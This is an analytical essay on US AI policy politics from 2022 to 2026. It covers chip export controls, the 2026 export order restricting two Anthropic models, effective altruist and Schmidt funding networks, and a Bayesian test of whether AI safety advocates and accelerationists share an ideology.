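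Libertarian accelerationists object to state control itself. Ben Horowitz of a16z used the Manhattan Project as an insult when he complained about Biden's approach to AI. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer writes that every technological revolution prompts calls for the government to manage or own the new technology, for the sake of safety, security, jobs or sharing the wealth.

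Pause campaigners would join him in opposing a government race to AGI, and would then disagree with him about almost everything else.

### The argument among effective altruists

The Commission's recommendation caused dismay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One user reported crying all day and thought that effective altruists shared the blame because they had taught and encouraged Aschenbrenner. Others replied that his teachers had surely not hoped for an arms race, and that a movement is not responsible for everything its former members write.

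Many AI policy specialists in the movement had supported chip controls. One critic thought a policy this hostile made sense only for people who already accepted an arms race. The critic also argued that the controls made a race less costly and more tempting by cutting economic ties between the United States and China. Defenders answered that the controls had slowed China without speeding up the United States. They also pointed to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank with effective altruist funding, which had tried to correct exaggerated claims about Chinese AI.

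Some users suspected that effective altruists in Washington were more hawkish than those on the Forum. Part of the evidence was a rumour that the person reporting it thought about 50% likely to be true. Another user checked the Commission's witnesses and found only one organisation with links to the movement, the Georgetown centre. On a quick reading, neither of its two testimonies clearly called for a race. A more mundane suggestion was that policy staff had adapted to Washington, where it is hard to be taken seriously when saying that AI will be immensely powerful but that there is no hurry to beat China to it.

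The Commission saw no conflict between the two policies. Its list of key recommendations began with the AGI project and also asked for more staff to enforce export controls. But this does not show that the controls led to the project. A China hawk with no ties to effective altruism would have had good reasons to want both, and Kuiken says that he proposed the project himself. The critics have a better case that the language of safety specialists encouraged the project. Officials who had heard from these specialists for years that China must not get powerful AI could easily conclude that America should hurry up and build it.

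### Government control in 2025 and 2026

Congress had not created the Commission's project by December 2026. The Genesis Mission, which Trump established by executive order in November 2025, is meant to speed up scientific research, though it sounds similar to the Commission's project because the order compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data and use them to train AI models for research in fields such as biotechnology and nuclear energy. The companies keep their own frontier models. The mission's purpose is closer to that of Chessen and Martell's programme than to a race for AGI.

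The government came closer to taking control in June 2026, when it used export law to restrict models that were already on sale. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company cut off every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

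Mythos was very good at finding weaknesses in software, and Fable was a version with extra protections for general release. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the technique mostly amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which other companies' models could do as well. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

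David Sacks, a leading opponent of AI regulation who had recently left his job as the White House's AI czar, took the danger more seriously. In a post quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), he argued that Fable might be too dangerous to release because, if its safeguards failed, people who should not have Mythos's hacking abilities would get them. Anthropic, though known for its warnings about AI, argued that the model was not too dangerous to release. Neither position is strong evidence of a change in philosophy, since Anthropic had a product to protect and Sacks had quarrelled with the company before.

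Marc Andreessen published a post on AI regulation around the same time, but accounts of it conflict. Coinlive describes the post as an ironic tribute to the compliance industry and government oversight that regulation would create, and as having no single conclusion. *A16z's Marc Andreessen Defends Targeted AI Regulation As US Tightens Controls* presents him as a sincere supporter of basic safety standards and protections against fraud. The ironic reading fits his earlier writing much better. Either way, the post is poor evidence that he supported the June order.

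Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that safety experts had been asking for a pause for years and that the White House might now have given them one. He thought the order could also be revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If the government applied the same rule to every laboratory, he wrote, developing frontier models could become unprofitable or even illegal, because so many of the researchers are foreign. He partly blamed Anthropic because it had lobbied harder than anyone for the government to take AI's dangers seriously.

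The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. Aschenbrenner had predicted that the government would step in once AI became powerful enough, and in a small way it did. It restricted who could use finished models, but it did not merge the laboratories, take over their research or stop them from training the next model.

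Some politicians wanted the government to own part of the companies instead. A week before the order to Anthropic, Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. It also reports that Bernie Sanders wanted to go further and that Anthropic was staying out of it. Shares would give the public some of the profits, but a minority stake would not by itself let the government decide what a laboratory builds.

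In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), describing AI as a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to "oligarchs". Aschenbrenner had also compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons and refused to trust chief executives with it. But he wanted the state to take charge so that America could win, while Ackerman wants to protect people's jobs, freedom and lives from the companies.

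## Other explanations for the agreement

Ackerman and Aschenbrenner both wanted the state to take charge of AI, but that doesn't show they share a philosophy. Safety advocates and accelerationists could also have reached the same policies without sharing a philosophy. They may believe the same things about how AI works, or want the same rule for different reasons. They may choose arguments and bills that have a chance in Congress, or rely on the same small circle of people and donors. Several of these explanations can be true at once.

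### Shared beliefs about computing power

Anyone who expects AGI within a few years, and thinks computing power decides who gets it, will care about chips and power stations, whatever their values. Their values will affect what they want done with the chips.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from the officials who designed the October 2022 chip controls. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, recalls that a small group arrived there in 2021 already convinced that computing power was central to AI, though they couldn't prove it. He credits their conviction to two developments in 2020. Dario Amodei and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published a paper on "scaling laws", which found that language models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. Each tenfold increase cut the paper's measure of a model's error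 by about 11 per cent. OpenAI then released GPT-3, which suggested that large investments in computing power would keep producing more capable models.

Chris McGuire, another of these officials, came to AI from nuclear arms control and had negotiated with Russia. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, he says that some colleagues were certain the scaling laws would hold, while he thought this was a strong possibility but not guaranteed. They all expected the controls to be worthwhile either way. Buchanan agrees that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions". The officials could therefore support the controls without agreeing about AGI, as long as they agreed that computing power mattered.

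Factual beliefs also help explain why people who are equally enthusiastic about AI disagreed over chip sales. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, believed that winning in AI is all about market share, according to Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda*. Every Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre is an American gain if he is right, but a loss if the race is to build AGI first. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, likewise traces the argument about chip exports to disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

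Torres could answer that expecting AGI is itself part of the ideology, since singularitarians expected it decades before there was much evidence. That objection is fair for 2021, when few people outside the laboratories believed in scaling and many of those who did had links to effective altruism or rationalism. It is much weaker for 2026, because ChatGPT came out a month after the controls and people with no interest in transhumanism have since been able to see the models improve. Believing that computing power is important has therefore become a steadily less useful sign of a person's philosophy.

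### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review proposed regulations. He expected to find regulators who knew little economics and businesses that wanted costly rules removed. Instead, many regulators knew quite a lot of economics, and some businesses were afraid he would get rid of the rules.

Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers support them because people who can't buy a legal drink on Sunday may buy an illegal one. The two groups have opposite hopes for how much people will drink, but they can support the same law without ever meeting.

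Sixteen years later, Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups. The Baptists supply a moral argument that politicians can repeat in public, and the bootleggers supply money. He also pointed out that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. They would not support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, for instance, because they want to limit competition, not consumption.

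Yandle's favourite 1970s example is a 1977 clean-air law that required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. So did producers of dirty coal in the eastern US, because a power company that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for cleaner coal from the West. A simple limit on emissions could also have cleaned the air, but it would not have protected the eastern producers.

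The theory fits fairly well with a 2023 proposal by some members of Congress to require a government licence for work on advanced AI. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, recommended licensing to a House committee, and that his colleague Jeff Alstott said he had shared a detailed plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. They wanted to limit the spread of dangerous systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman had also urged Congress to adopt licensing, and critics suspected that he wanted protection from competitors. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that only some companies could cope with a licensing system and that it would entrench the existing leaders.

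Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder, disagreed. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, argued that rules for the most powerful models would put costs on OpenAI and Anthropic and spare start-ups that were building less dangerous systems. Who is right depends on the details of the rules, as Yandle would expect. A licence required only for the largest training runs would not affect most start-ups, though it might stop one from ever catching up with the leading companies. Those companies would be protected far more if every developer needed a licence.

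The companies' behaviour gives the theory only partial support. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", although his company would probably have been one of the winners. Altman fits the theory better, because OpenAI's enthusiasm for compulsory oversight did not last. By March 2025 it was asking the White House for voluntary testing and protection from state laws. But a new president was in office by then, and OpenAI may simply have asked for what it thought it could get.

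Yandle's theory works best when the campaigners and the people who profit are different. Anthropic's leaders fear advanced AI and also sell it, so their motives are hard to separate. Yandle noticed something similar in the climate politics of the 1990s, when American corn growers defended their ethanol subsidy as a way to fight global warming. He described such interest groups as bootleggers "in Baptist costumes". Some critics see the rivalry with China as a similar disguise. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) calls it a "convenient shield" for an industry that wants to avoid regulation. That may be true of some companies, but their motives would not show that Jim Banks is insincere.

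### Choosing arguments and bills that can pass

*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by an economist who served under several presidents, finds that the moral arguments that win in Washington can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. An advocate whose aims stay the same therefore has to keep changing the reasons they give for them.

Buchanan says he and his colleagues were convinced that AI would become extremely important, but they justified the chip controls by talking about nuclear weapons and code-breaking. He insists that everything they said was true. It was also much easier to defend than their view of AI in 2022, when most officials were thinking about Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Anyone who relied on the official justification would have learned little about why this group started working on the policy.

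The Future of Life Institute did something similar in its 2025 letter to the White House, changing its argument but keeping its request for a moratorium. Staff inside government have to adapt more. When Politico asked about an externally funded AI fellow on the House Science Committee, a spokesperson said the fellow worked to advance the committee's priorities, which included "innovation and American competitiveness".

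Advocates also choose which bills to work on, and this can make two groups look closer than they are. Suppose a safety group would like ten laws, and China hawks or accelerationists already support three of them. If the group has a small staff, it will sensibly work on those three. It will then have had allies from the other camps on every bill in its lobbying record, even though those camps didn't support the other seven laws it wanted.

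Safety advocates and hawks worked together on chip controls rather than on a pause in AI development partly because of what Congress would support. The Wire China (2025) reports that both parties in Congress cheered the 2022 chip rules and that Republicans wanted stricter ones. A pause had nothing like that support.

Adaptation explains only part of the agreement. In 2025 safety groups defended the GAIN AI Act while the White House was trying to block it. They had powerful allies in the Senate and so had some chance of success, but a group that only wanted to please the administration would have dropped the bill. Adaptation seems to have changed the reasons safety advocates gave more than the policies they wanted.

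### Matheny, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt

The same few people and donors keep appearing in the history of American AI policy, and Matheny is the best example. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre of longtermist research founded by Nick Bostrom. In 2019 he became the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and Eric Schmidt chaired. From March 2021 to June 2022 he held senior posts on technology and national security in the Biden White House. He then left to run RAND, and in 2023 he joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

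Matheny brought colleagues with him. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he hired Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. So taxpayers covered Buchanan's pay while he worked at the White House, although Open Philanthropy had funded CSET almost entirely.

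Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants reached many of the institutions that advise Washington on AI. Politico lists these among others:

| Recipient | Grant | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million, for work on AI safety | 2017 |
| CSET | $55 million, then $42 million | 2019 and 2021 |
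| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million, for its first fellows | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
| RAND | $5.5 million for AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity | 2023 |

The Horizon Institute, which Open Philanthropy effectively created, pays for experts to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In 2023, each of the three senators leading on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Matheny was once on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

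Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to write rules on subjects in which their funders had a stake. Horizon replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not select people for their views on long-term risk. This conflicts slightly with a 2022 Open Philanthropy document, which said the programme would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophes, although it also said that it did not expect them to hold any particular worldview.

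Schmidt also built a network of his own. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how his philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid the salary of a man who became chief of staff at the White House science office, and had similar arrangements for other staff there. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies at the time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook".

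The press accounts may overstate how deliberate these networks were. Both Horizon and its critics say such programmes grew because the government employs too few people who understand technology. An office that needs someone who can explain AI chips tends to hire from the few places that study them, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy and Schmidt funded much of that research.

### The charge that longtermists pushed a new cold war

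The boldest claim about these networks is that they produced US chip policy. In May 2023 Jacob Davis argued in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* that longtermists had played a key role in the October 2022 controls, which most commentators had attributed to ordinary protectionism and hostility to China. His evidence came from public documents. Matheny had urged Congress in 2020 to restrict sales of chipmaking machinery, and Saif Khan of CSET had repeatedly called for chip controls before he joined the National Security Council. One of Khan's co-authors was Carrick Flynn, a longtermist who later ran for Congress. Davis went further in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), writing that the controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET.

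The Wire China later interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials and confirmed much of this account. Gregory Allen told the publication that CSET and Schmidt's commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject. By 2021, Matheny, Buchanan, Khan and Tarun Chhabra had moved into the administration from CSET, and McGuire had moved there from the commission's staff. Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect of the controls. Some effective altruists who thought Davis's article was biased still accepted that CSET had made a major contribution.

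But these officials were building on existing policy. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, and in 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. McGuire says that he and his colleagues applied the same rule to a whole country instead of one company. Lawfare reported in 2022 that experts saw the controls as the latest step in a years-long development. The Cairo Review, which is very critical of effective altruism's influence, also traces the controls to a wider enthusiasm in Washington, shared by Jake Sullivan, for "choke point technologies".

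The president and his national security adviser had their own reasons, none of which required caring about the far future. Officials told The Wire China that the team received instructions to start work on chipmaking machinery during the presidential transition. Joe Biden wanted the controls kept narrow, but he told his staff to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more generally. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 then made the White House hurry.

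The word "longtermist" is the weakest part of the charge. It fits Flynn, and there is some basis for applying it to Matheny, who has described human survival as a topic of unmatched importance. But working at a think tank with effective altruist funding does not make someone a longtermist, and CSET says that it chooses its own research and recommendations. Davis also counted Schmidt as a longtermist. Some effective altruists objected that Schmidt had never endorsed longtermism and seemed to regard AI as a dangerous weapon that America should have first, as an earlier generation regarded the atomic bomb. Others answered that if people keep doing harm in the name of AI risk, the movement that made AI risk its main cause deserves some blame, whatever those people call themselves. This may be a reasonable way to judge a movement's effects, but it is not evidence of what Schmidt believes.

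The CSET group probably influenced the controls most in what they covered and how early they came. A hawkish White House would very likely have restricted chipmaking machinery even without the group. It is less clear that the White House would have stopped sales of AI chips a month before ChatGPT's release, when, as Buchanan says, not many people cared about AI.

In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, instead accused large AI companies of using fellows to advance an "anti-competitive agenda" inside the Biden administration. He named Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also published a letter to Matheny that accused RAND of playing an "outsized role" in drafting Biden's 2023 order on AI. RAND had played down its part, describing it as initial recommendations for some provisions.

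Cruz's theory explains the chip controls poorly. Anthropic had no product on sale when the controls were introduced in October 2022, and its letter urging the Trump administration to keep them came more than two years later. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Moskovitz told Politico that any profit from Anthropic would go to his philanthropic work, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

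### Whether the network supports the shared-ideology thesis

Groups that share people and funding can come to agree in two ways. A donor may find and promote people who hold certain beliefs. The network is then how an ideology gets into government, and evidence of the network partly supports Torres and Gebru. Or the staff may hold many different beliefs and work on whatever their employers pay for, which would produce agreement without a shared ideology.

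The evidence suggests some of both. Buchanan seems to have meant what he said about computing power, since he argued for its importance in *Foreign Affairs* before joining the government and still describes his position on the controls as "maximalist". Chhabra now runs national security policy at Anthropic, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, which fits either explanation. But the beliefs these men have defended in public are about chips and China. Pirate Wires doubts that everyone who wrote AI policy for Biden even agreed that an American lead should be the priority.

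The network's links mostly join safety advocates to national security officials and the laboratories. The press accounts do not connect Open Philanthropy's grants with Guillaume Verdon or Marc Andreessen's firm, and a thesis about safety advocates and accelerationists needs such a connection. The closest is OpenAI, which received the $30 million grant and whose Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, a software company that Moskovitz founded and ran. Anyone who classes OpenAI as accelerationist can count this as a tie between the camps.

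The network therefore gives some support to Gebru's argument that people who feared AGI helped build the companies now racing to develop it. The network is also an alternative to the shared-ideology thesis as an explanation for the chip controls, because a few well-placed people could bring about that policy without agreeing with accelerationists on anything.

### Sabatier's three levels of belief

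The political scientist Paul Sabatier spent much of his career studying why the same people oppose one another for years over subjects such as air pollution and water. In 1988 he set out the advocacy coalition framework, which he later developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith. An advocacy coalition is a group of officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists who share important beliefs about a policy area and coordinate their work over a long period. The framework sorts their beliefs into three levels:

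| Level | What it covers | How easily it changes | Examples from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep core beliefs | Basic values and views of human nature, in every area of life | Hardly ever; Sabatier compared a change to a religious conversion | Whether humanity should spread through the galaxy; whether machine descendants would be a good outcome |
| Policy core beliefs | How serious a problem is, what causes it and who should deal with it, across one policy area | Slowly, usually after years of evidence or a large shock | Whether AGI could kill everyone; whether the state should restrain developers |
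| Secondary preferences | Particular rules, budgets and procedures | Fairly easily, through bargaining or new information | Whether to count memory bandwidth in chip limits; whether Congress gets 30 days to block a licence |

In Sabatier's account, policy core beliefs hold a coalition together. Members may argue about secondary matters and will give up their positions on these first when they have to compromise.

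People usually support a bill because of deeper beliefs, and many different sets of beliefs can lead to support for the same bill, so an observer can't infer the beliefs from the support. For example, one person might support location tracking for exported chips because inspectors could use it to enforce a treaty with China, another because it would help keep China behind, and a third only because they dislike smuggling. They disagree about the purpose of the policy, and may also have quite different beliefs about the purpose of human life.

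Torres's account is consistent with the framework. Torres places the agreement between the camps mainly in the deep core, in their shared hope of a civilisation among the stars, and concedes that they disagree about the size of the risk and the role of government, which are policy core beliefs. Sabatier's levels allow for this combination, since two people with the same basic values can reach different views of a particular problem. But if the camps share deep core beliefs and not policy core beliefs, their agreement on a bill has to come from something else, such as a bargain or a common interest. Lobbying records are therefore a poor place to look for the shared ideology.

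The expectation that AGI will come soon is hard to place in the table. It probably belongs in the policy core because it is a belief about how one technology works. People who share it agree on more than a single bill, but they still may not form a coalition. Sacks and Amodei could agree completely about the importance of computing power and still oppose each other on who should be allowed to buy it.

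Sabatier also advised researchers to follow a policy area for a decade or more, because in a shorter study they can mistake a temporary alliance for a lasting one. The chip dispute has lasted only about four years. In that time safety advocates and China hawks have supported limits on sales under two presidents and through several bills, which is at least early evidence of a lasting alliance. Safety advocates and accelerationists have no comparable record of working together.

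## Testing the shared-ideology thesis against the record

Some safety advocates and some accelerationists have backed limits on chip sales to China. A shared ideology would explain this, but distrust of China or a need for the same allies in Congress would explain it equally well. Agreement supports the shared-ideology thesis only if it is more likely when the thesis is true than when it is false, and the strength of the support depends on how much more likely it is.

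### How much an agreement can prove

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work this out. It is simplest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 30 per cent probability means odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43.

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of the claim unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example of a high ratio. Of the Americans who died in 2000, 57 per cent were 75 or older, compared with 5.6 per cent of those who survived the year. The ratio is about 10, so learning that a randomly chosen American was at least 75 multiplies the odds that they died that year by about 10.

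The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has such statistics for AI politics. Suppose someone gives the shared-ideology thesis a 30 per cent chance of being true. They think the two camps had a 70 per cent chance of agreeing on chips if the thesis is true, and a 60 per cent chance if it is false, since a common fear of China could easily produce the same agreement.

*(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.7 ÷ 0.6) = 0.5*

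Odds of 0.5 are a probability of one third, so belief in the thesis rises from 30 to about 33 per cent. Raising it to 50 per cent would require a likelihood ratio of 2.33, which means agreement would need a probability of only 0.3 if the thesis were false. Anyone who finds the agreement on chips striking has to explain why it would have been so unlikely if the thesis were false.

Agreement on all four policies would raise belief in the thesis to 44 per cent if each agreement had the same likelihood ratio and was independent of the others. The odds would then be 0.43 × 1.85, or about 0.79.

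The agreements are not independent. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon (2017) explain that the likelihood ratios of separate pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one piece would not change how likely we think the next is. Their cautionary example is the mesosome, a structure that biologists in the 1950s and 1960s saw inside bacteria using several preparation methods and both light and electron microscopes. Most scientists later concluded that it was an artefact, partly because of new preparation methods. Stegenga and Menon call this "pseudorobustness". They think a shared assumption does little harm if it is very well established, but matters if it is controversial.

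The controversial assumption is that the United States must get powerful AI before China does. Chip limits slow China down, quicker permits and a government project speed the United States up, and the language of a race restates the assumption. If we know that two people both accept it, we can guess most of their positions on the four policies. If the assumption completely explained those positions, the last three agreements would add no evidence, and belief in the thesis would stay at 33 per cent. The right figure is between 33 and 44 per cent, probably near 33.

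Agreement on all four policies could even support the shared-ideology thesis less than agreement on one of them does. Stegenga and Menon show that this can happen even when each piece of evidence supports a hypothesis on its own. The four policies together are more or less the programme of a China hawk, so backing all of them may be stronger evidence of hawkishness than backing any one.

Disagreement has to count too. If agreement on a policy has a probability of 0.7 under the thesis and 0.6 otherwise, disagreement has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, a ratio of 0.75. That would lower belief from 30 to 24 per cent. Anyone who starts with four policies on which the camps seemed to agree has already left out the pause, the release of open models, state safety laws and international treaties, on which they mostly disagreed. With four agreements and four disagreements, all treated as independent,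 belief falls to 20 per cent. (The disagreements aren't independent either, since most of them come from different estimates of the risk. So 20 per cent is no more reliable than 44.)

Accelerationists also split among themselves. In 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to keep strict limits on chip sales to China, while David Sacks and Nvidia pushed to allow sales. If such a split is half as likely when the thesis is true as when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.5. Multiplying the odds of 0.5 left after the first agreement by this ratio gives odds of 0.25, or a 20 per cent probability that the thesis is true. A defender of the thesis could reasonably put the ratio closer to 1, since people can share a goal and still disagree about chip sales.

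People who start with different beliefs will still disagree at the end:

| Belief at the start | After one agreement | After four independent agreements | After one agreement and one split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 17% | 6% |
| 30% | 33% | 44% | 20% |
| 70% | 73% | 81% | 58% |

None of the columns would convince a sceptic of the shared-ideology thesis. Better numbers would have to come from the record. Four questions help to find them: whether outsiders hold the same position, whether members of each camp dissent, whether both camps have the same reasons, and whether the agreement lasted once their interests diverged.

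### Outsiders who hold the same position

If many people with no interest in transhumanism or the far future support a policy, agreement on it is likely whether or not the thesis is true. Agreement on chip limits is therefore very weak evidence for the thesis. China hawks wrote the bills, and support kept spreading. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) reports that in June 2026 John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, backed a bipartisan bill to protect the controls. In September, Senate Democrats including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren pressed Donald Trump over his dealings with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Moolenaar and Warren agree about chips, though nobody has suggested that they share a worldview.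 Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes a "bipartisan eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment" in Congress.

The race argument is also common among outsiders. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) lists AI alongside Taiwan and supply chains in both chambers' plans to counter Beijing. A lawmaker drafting such a bill sees AI as one part of a long rivalry with China.

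Faster permits had the widest support, with backing from oil companies, wind developers and trade unions. The best-known proposal for a government AGI project also came from outsiders, in this case a commission on China.

The outsiders show that the agreement did not require a shared ideology, but they don't show that a shared ideology played no part. A Baptist may support closing bars on Sunday for religious reasons even if his atheist neighbour supports it for the sake of quiet.

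### Dissent within each camp

Dissent matters because a worldview that strongly shaped policy would lead most of its holders to agree. Hardly any self-described accelerationists publicly backed tighter limits on chips, and some safety advocates thought the controls made the race worse. Prominent people on both sides opposed the AGI project. Dan Hendrycks argued that China would sabotage it, and Ben Horowitz disliked the secrecy of the original Manhattan Project.

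Permits and the language of the race look different, because nearly all the dissent comes from the safety camp. Accelerationists have no obvious reason to oppose power stations or an American victory. Pause campaigners do, and a small poll suggests they are a large part of the camp. A commenter in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported 39 votes on what to do about AGI. Thirteen per cent wanted nobody ever to build it, 26 per cent wanted some form of pause now, and 21 per cent wanted one if a particular event occurred or AI crossed a threshold. Another 31 per cent preferred other regulation. The commenter warned that the voters did not necessarily represent the money, power or influence in effective altruism, which matters because the people with money and influence are the ones who lobby Congress.

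Counting only the lobbyists would make the safety camp look closer to the accelerationists than it is, while counting every Forum user would overstate the distance, since few of those users affect any law.

### Whether the reasons were the same

In the chip dispute, safety advocates wanted fewer developers of dangerous AI, more time for testing and a way to verify treaties, while the accelerationists who opposed them talked about market share. On permits, the two sides' stated reasons were closer, since Anthropic and the Trump administration both cited prosperity and national security. Both camps also believed AI would decide the balance of power, but they disagreed about whether a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of moving too fast.

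Hardly anyone defended these policies as steps towards an interstellar civilisation. Guillaume Verdon's philosophy would supply such a reason for building power stations, but safety advocates don't share it. However, this is only weak evidence against the thesis, because people may not state their main reasons. Mentioning such a goal would be unwise for anyone who wants something from a Senate committee, and Ben Buchanan's colleagues justified the 2022 controls by citing nuclear weapons while thinking mainly about AI.

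### Whether the agreement lasted

An alliance of convenience should end when it stops serving its members' interests. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. By December, when Nvidia had little business left to lose in China and faced a scandal, Jensen Huang was offering senators software to locate his chips. His position followed the company's interests rather closely. The alliance that lasted through two presidencies was between safety advocates and China hawks.

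The agreement on permits has not had a comparable test. Laboratories need electricity whether or not they fear AGI, so their interests have not yet diverged from the accelerationists'. Safety and business interests did diverge in July 2025, when Trump dropped Biden's security and testing conditions. Anthropic still applauded the faster permits, as a company that mainly needed power would.

People continued to describe AI as a race with China, but this never led to agreement on what companies should have to do. Each camp used China to argue for its own position on open models and testing.

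| Policy | Do outsiders hold the same position? | Do members dissent? | Are the reasons the same? | Did the agreement last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip limits | Yes: China hawks and members of both parties | Yes: most accelerationists, some safety advocates | No | No, except between safety advocates and hawks |
| Faster permits | Yes: energy companies and unions | Yes, among people who want a pause; little among accelerationists | Partly: prosperity and security, but safety advocates also had an argument about oversight | Yes, but without a serious conflict of interest |
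| The race with China | Yes: most of Washington | Yes, among safety advocates who oppose the race | Partly: the camps weigh the risks of haste differently | As a slogan, but not as agreement on rules |
| A government AGI project | Yes: the commission that proposed it | Yes, heavily in both camps | No | There was too little agreement to last |

The only real agreements between parts of the two camps are on faster permits and the race language. These policies also have the widest support among outsiders, so agreement on them is poor evidence of a special bond between the camps.

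### The same policies without the laboratories

The table leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because some people classify them as safety advocates and others as accelerationists. If a laboratory counted as a member of both camps, any policy it supported would look like agreement between them.

| Policy | Accelerationists and their allies | Safety advocates | What they still agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
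| Chip limits | Sacks wanted sales; the Alliance for the Future accepted narrow controls on adversaries | Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wanted limits | At most, that some controls on adversaries make sense |
| Faster permits | Sacks helped write the AI Action Plan; Marc Andreessen wants abundant energy | Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted faster permits; the Future of Life Institute wanted proof of security before companies got special access to the grid | Faster permits, in one group's case |
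| The race with China | Andreessen and his firm | Americans for Responsible Innovation and Scott Alexander; Max Tegmark rejects the race | That America should lead |
| A government AGI project | Adam Thierer and Horowitz objected to state control | Hendrycks, among others, objected; Leopold Aschenbrenner was in favour | Mostly, that it is a bad idea |

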